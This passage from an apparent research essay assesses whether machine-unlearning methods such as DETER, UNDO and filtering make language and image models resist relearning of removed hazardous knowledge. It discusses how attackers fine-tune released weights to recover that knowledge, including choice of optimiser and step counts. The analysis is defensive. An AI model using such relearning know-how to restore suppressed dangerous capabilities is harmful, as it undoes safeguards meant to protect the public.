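With $\alpha = 0.9999$, each step replaces a ten-thousandth of the old weights with random noise, while the other two terms preserve performance on the retain set and reduce it on the forget set. UNDO also damages the weights and then repairs the model, but it does all the damage at once.

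Tran and Woo tested their method on image classifiers and scored each network by adding up its error rate over 100 passes of relearning, so a higher score means slower relearning. In one comparison, a network retrained without the forgotten images scored 44.9. Training on random labels scored 30.8, SCRUB 8.4, and simple fine-tuning on the retained images 4.3. Tran and Woo's method generally did well, but the retrained network scored highest in nearly all of their experiments. Their method therefore came closer to the durability of never having learned, without surpassing it. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, methods that push the weights away from the original also proved less durable than never having learned.

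The advantage disappeared when Tran and Woo made Stable Diffusion, an image generator, forget how to produce nude images. They used Adam for relearning in this experiment, whereas their theory assumes plain gradient descent. Adding noise and gradient ascent to two existing unlearning methods lowered the delay from 538 to 517 for one and from 530 to 507 for the other, so the models relearned slightly faster. (These scores use a different measure of error from those for classifiers.) An attacker can choose the optimiser, so a delay that depends on plain gradient descent offers little protection.

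Methods other than DETER have shown this effect. Yong and colleagues' Amnesiac network resisted fine-tuning longer than networks without the knowledge, as did Luo and colleagues' grammar model for the lowest-level rules. But both networks were small, and neither method was a practical way to remove hazardous knowledge.

### The argument from retraining

Could there be a proof that unlearned models must relearn faster than models that never learned? A simple argument rules it out. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the corpus and $F$ the forget set, and consider the unlearning procedure

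$$U(\theta, D, F) = A(D \setminus F)$$

Retraining from scratch discards a trained model's weights $\theta$ and pretrains a new model without the forget set. The result is a filtered model, so it relearns exactly as slowly as one under any attack. Tran and Woo, like many others, call this exact unlearning and then set it aside because it takes too much compute. But a procedure that takes too much compute to be practical can still disprove a claim about all unlearning procedures. Judging by Glarou and Jaggi's results, a developer who retrained with DETER would get a model that resists relearning for longer than an ordinary filtered one.

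This doesn't help a developer who can't afford to retrain. The question then is how durable suppression can be with a given amount of compute. A theorem could still set limits on that, or on what is possible for developers who no longer have the original corpus. There is a large gap between the known examples. In one small experiment, UNDO matched a filtered model with 60 to 80% of the compute for retraining, while LOCUS takes about half an hour on one chip but only slows recovery. DETER's suppression steps need little compute, but a developer has to carry them out during a pretraining run.

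The other obstacle is that suppression has to be selective. Replacing all of a model's weights with random numbers takes almost no compute, and the model would then need something close to a full pretraining run to relearn medicine, but it would also be useless. Durability is difficult only because the model has to keep its other abilities, some of which share representations with the target knowledge. Medicine and biology overlap so much that every method in Glarou and Jaggi's study, including plain filtering, raised the loss on biology questions.

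No safeguard can make an attack require more compute than pretraining a new model, because an attacker with that much compute can ignore the released weights and pretrain on a corpus that includes the missing subject. DETER falls far short of this limit, since the fine-tuning that undid it in the largest model used about one ten-thousandth as many tokens as pretraining.

### Missing information and slow learning

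Relearning tests that use text on the target subject measure only speed, which may reveal little about what information a model contains. A model can be very slow to show information it contains, or quickly learn a fact it had no information about. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, for example, reached the reference loss within a few steps.

Filtering guarantees that information is missing to the extent that the filter works. DETER weakens this guarantee because the removed medical pages still influence the weights, through gradients with their sign reversed. Gradient ascent could therefore leave a trace of a fact by making the right answer conspicuously unlikely.

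In practice the trace may be too faint to use. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token on a medical page, including those that only carry grammar, so the few tokens that carry facts may not stand out. Glarou and Jaggi's attacks don't show whether the weights contain anything recoverable, because they used only medical papers, which supply the knowledge themselves. One could test this by fine-tuning a DETER model on some medical facts and testing it on unrelated ones, as Deeb and Roger did, or by fine-tuning it on WikiText and checking whether it gains any medical knowledge that a filtered model doesn't. If both models gained equally little, DETER would have made relearning harder without giving attackers any usable information.

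Whether missing knowledge or slow learning protects a model more depends on whether the attacker has the relevant papers. An attacker without them can't get the knowledge from a well-filtered model, so making that model slower to learn from the papers adds no protection. An attacker who has them can teach the model what it lacks, so the only protection is slow learning, and how slow it is depends on the attacker's skill. Glarou and Jaggi found that an attack on their main models was less efficient when fine-tuning used a different optimiser from pretraining, so they used the same one for both. Nobody knows whether a better choice of optimiser would reduce the 51 steps further.

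They suggest combining suppression with token filtering, which might resist both kinds of attacker better than either method alone. But suppression would still train the model on medical text that the filter had removed, so anyone trying this would need to check for leaked facts as well as count the fine-tuning steps needed to recover the knowledge.
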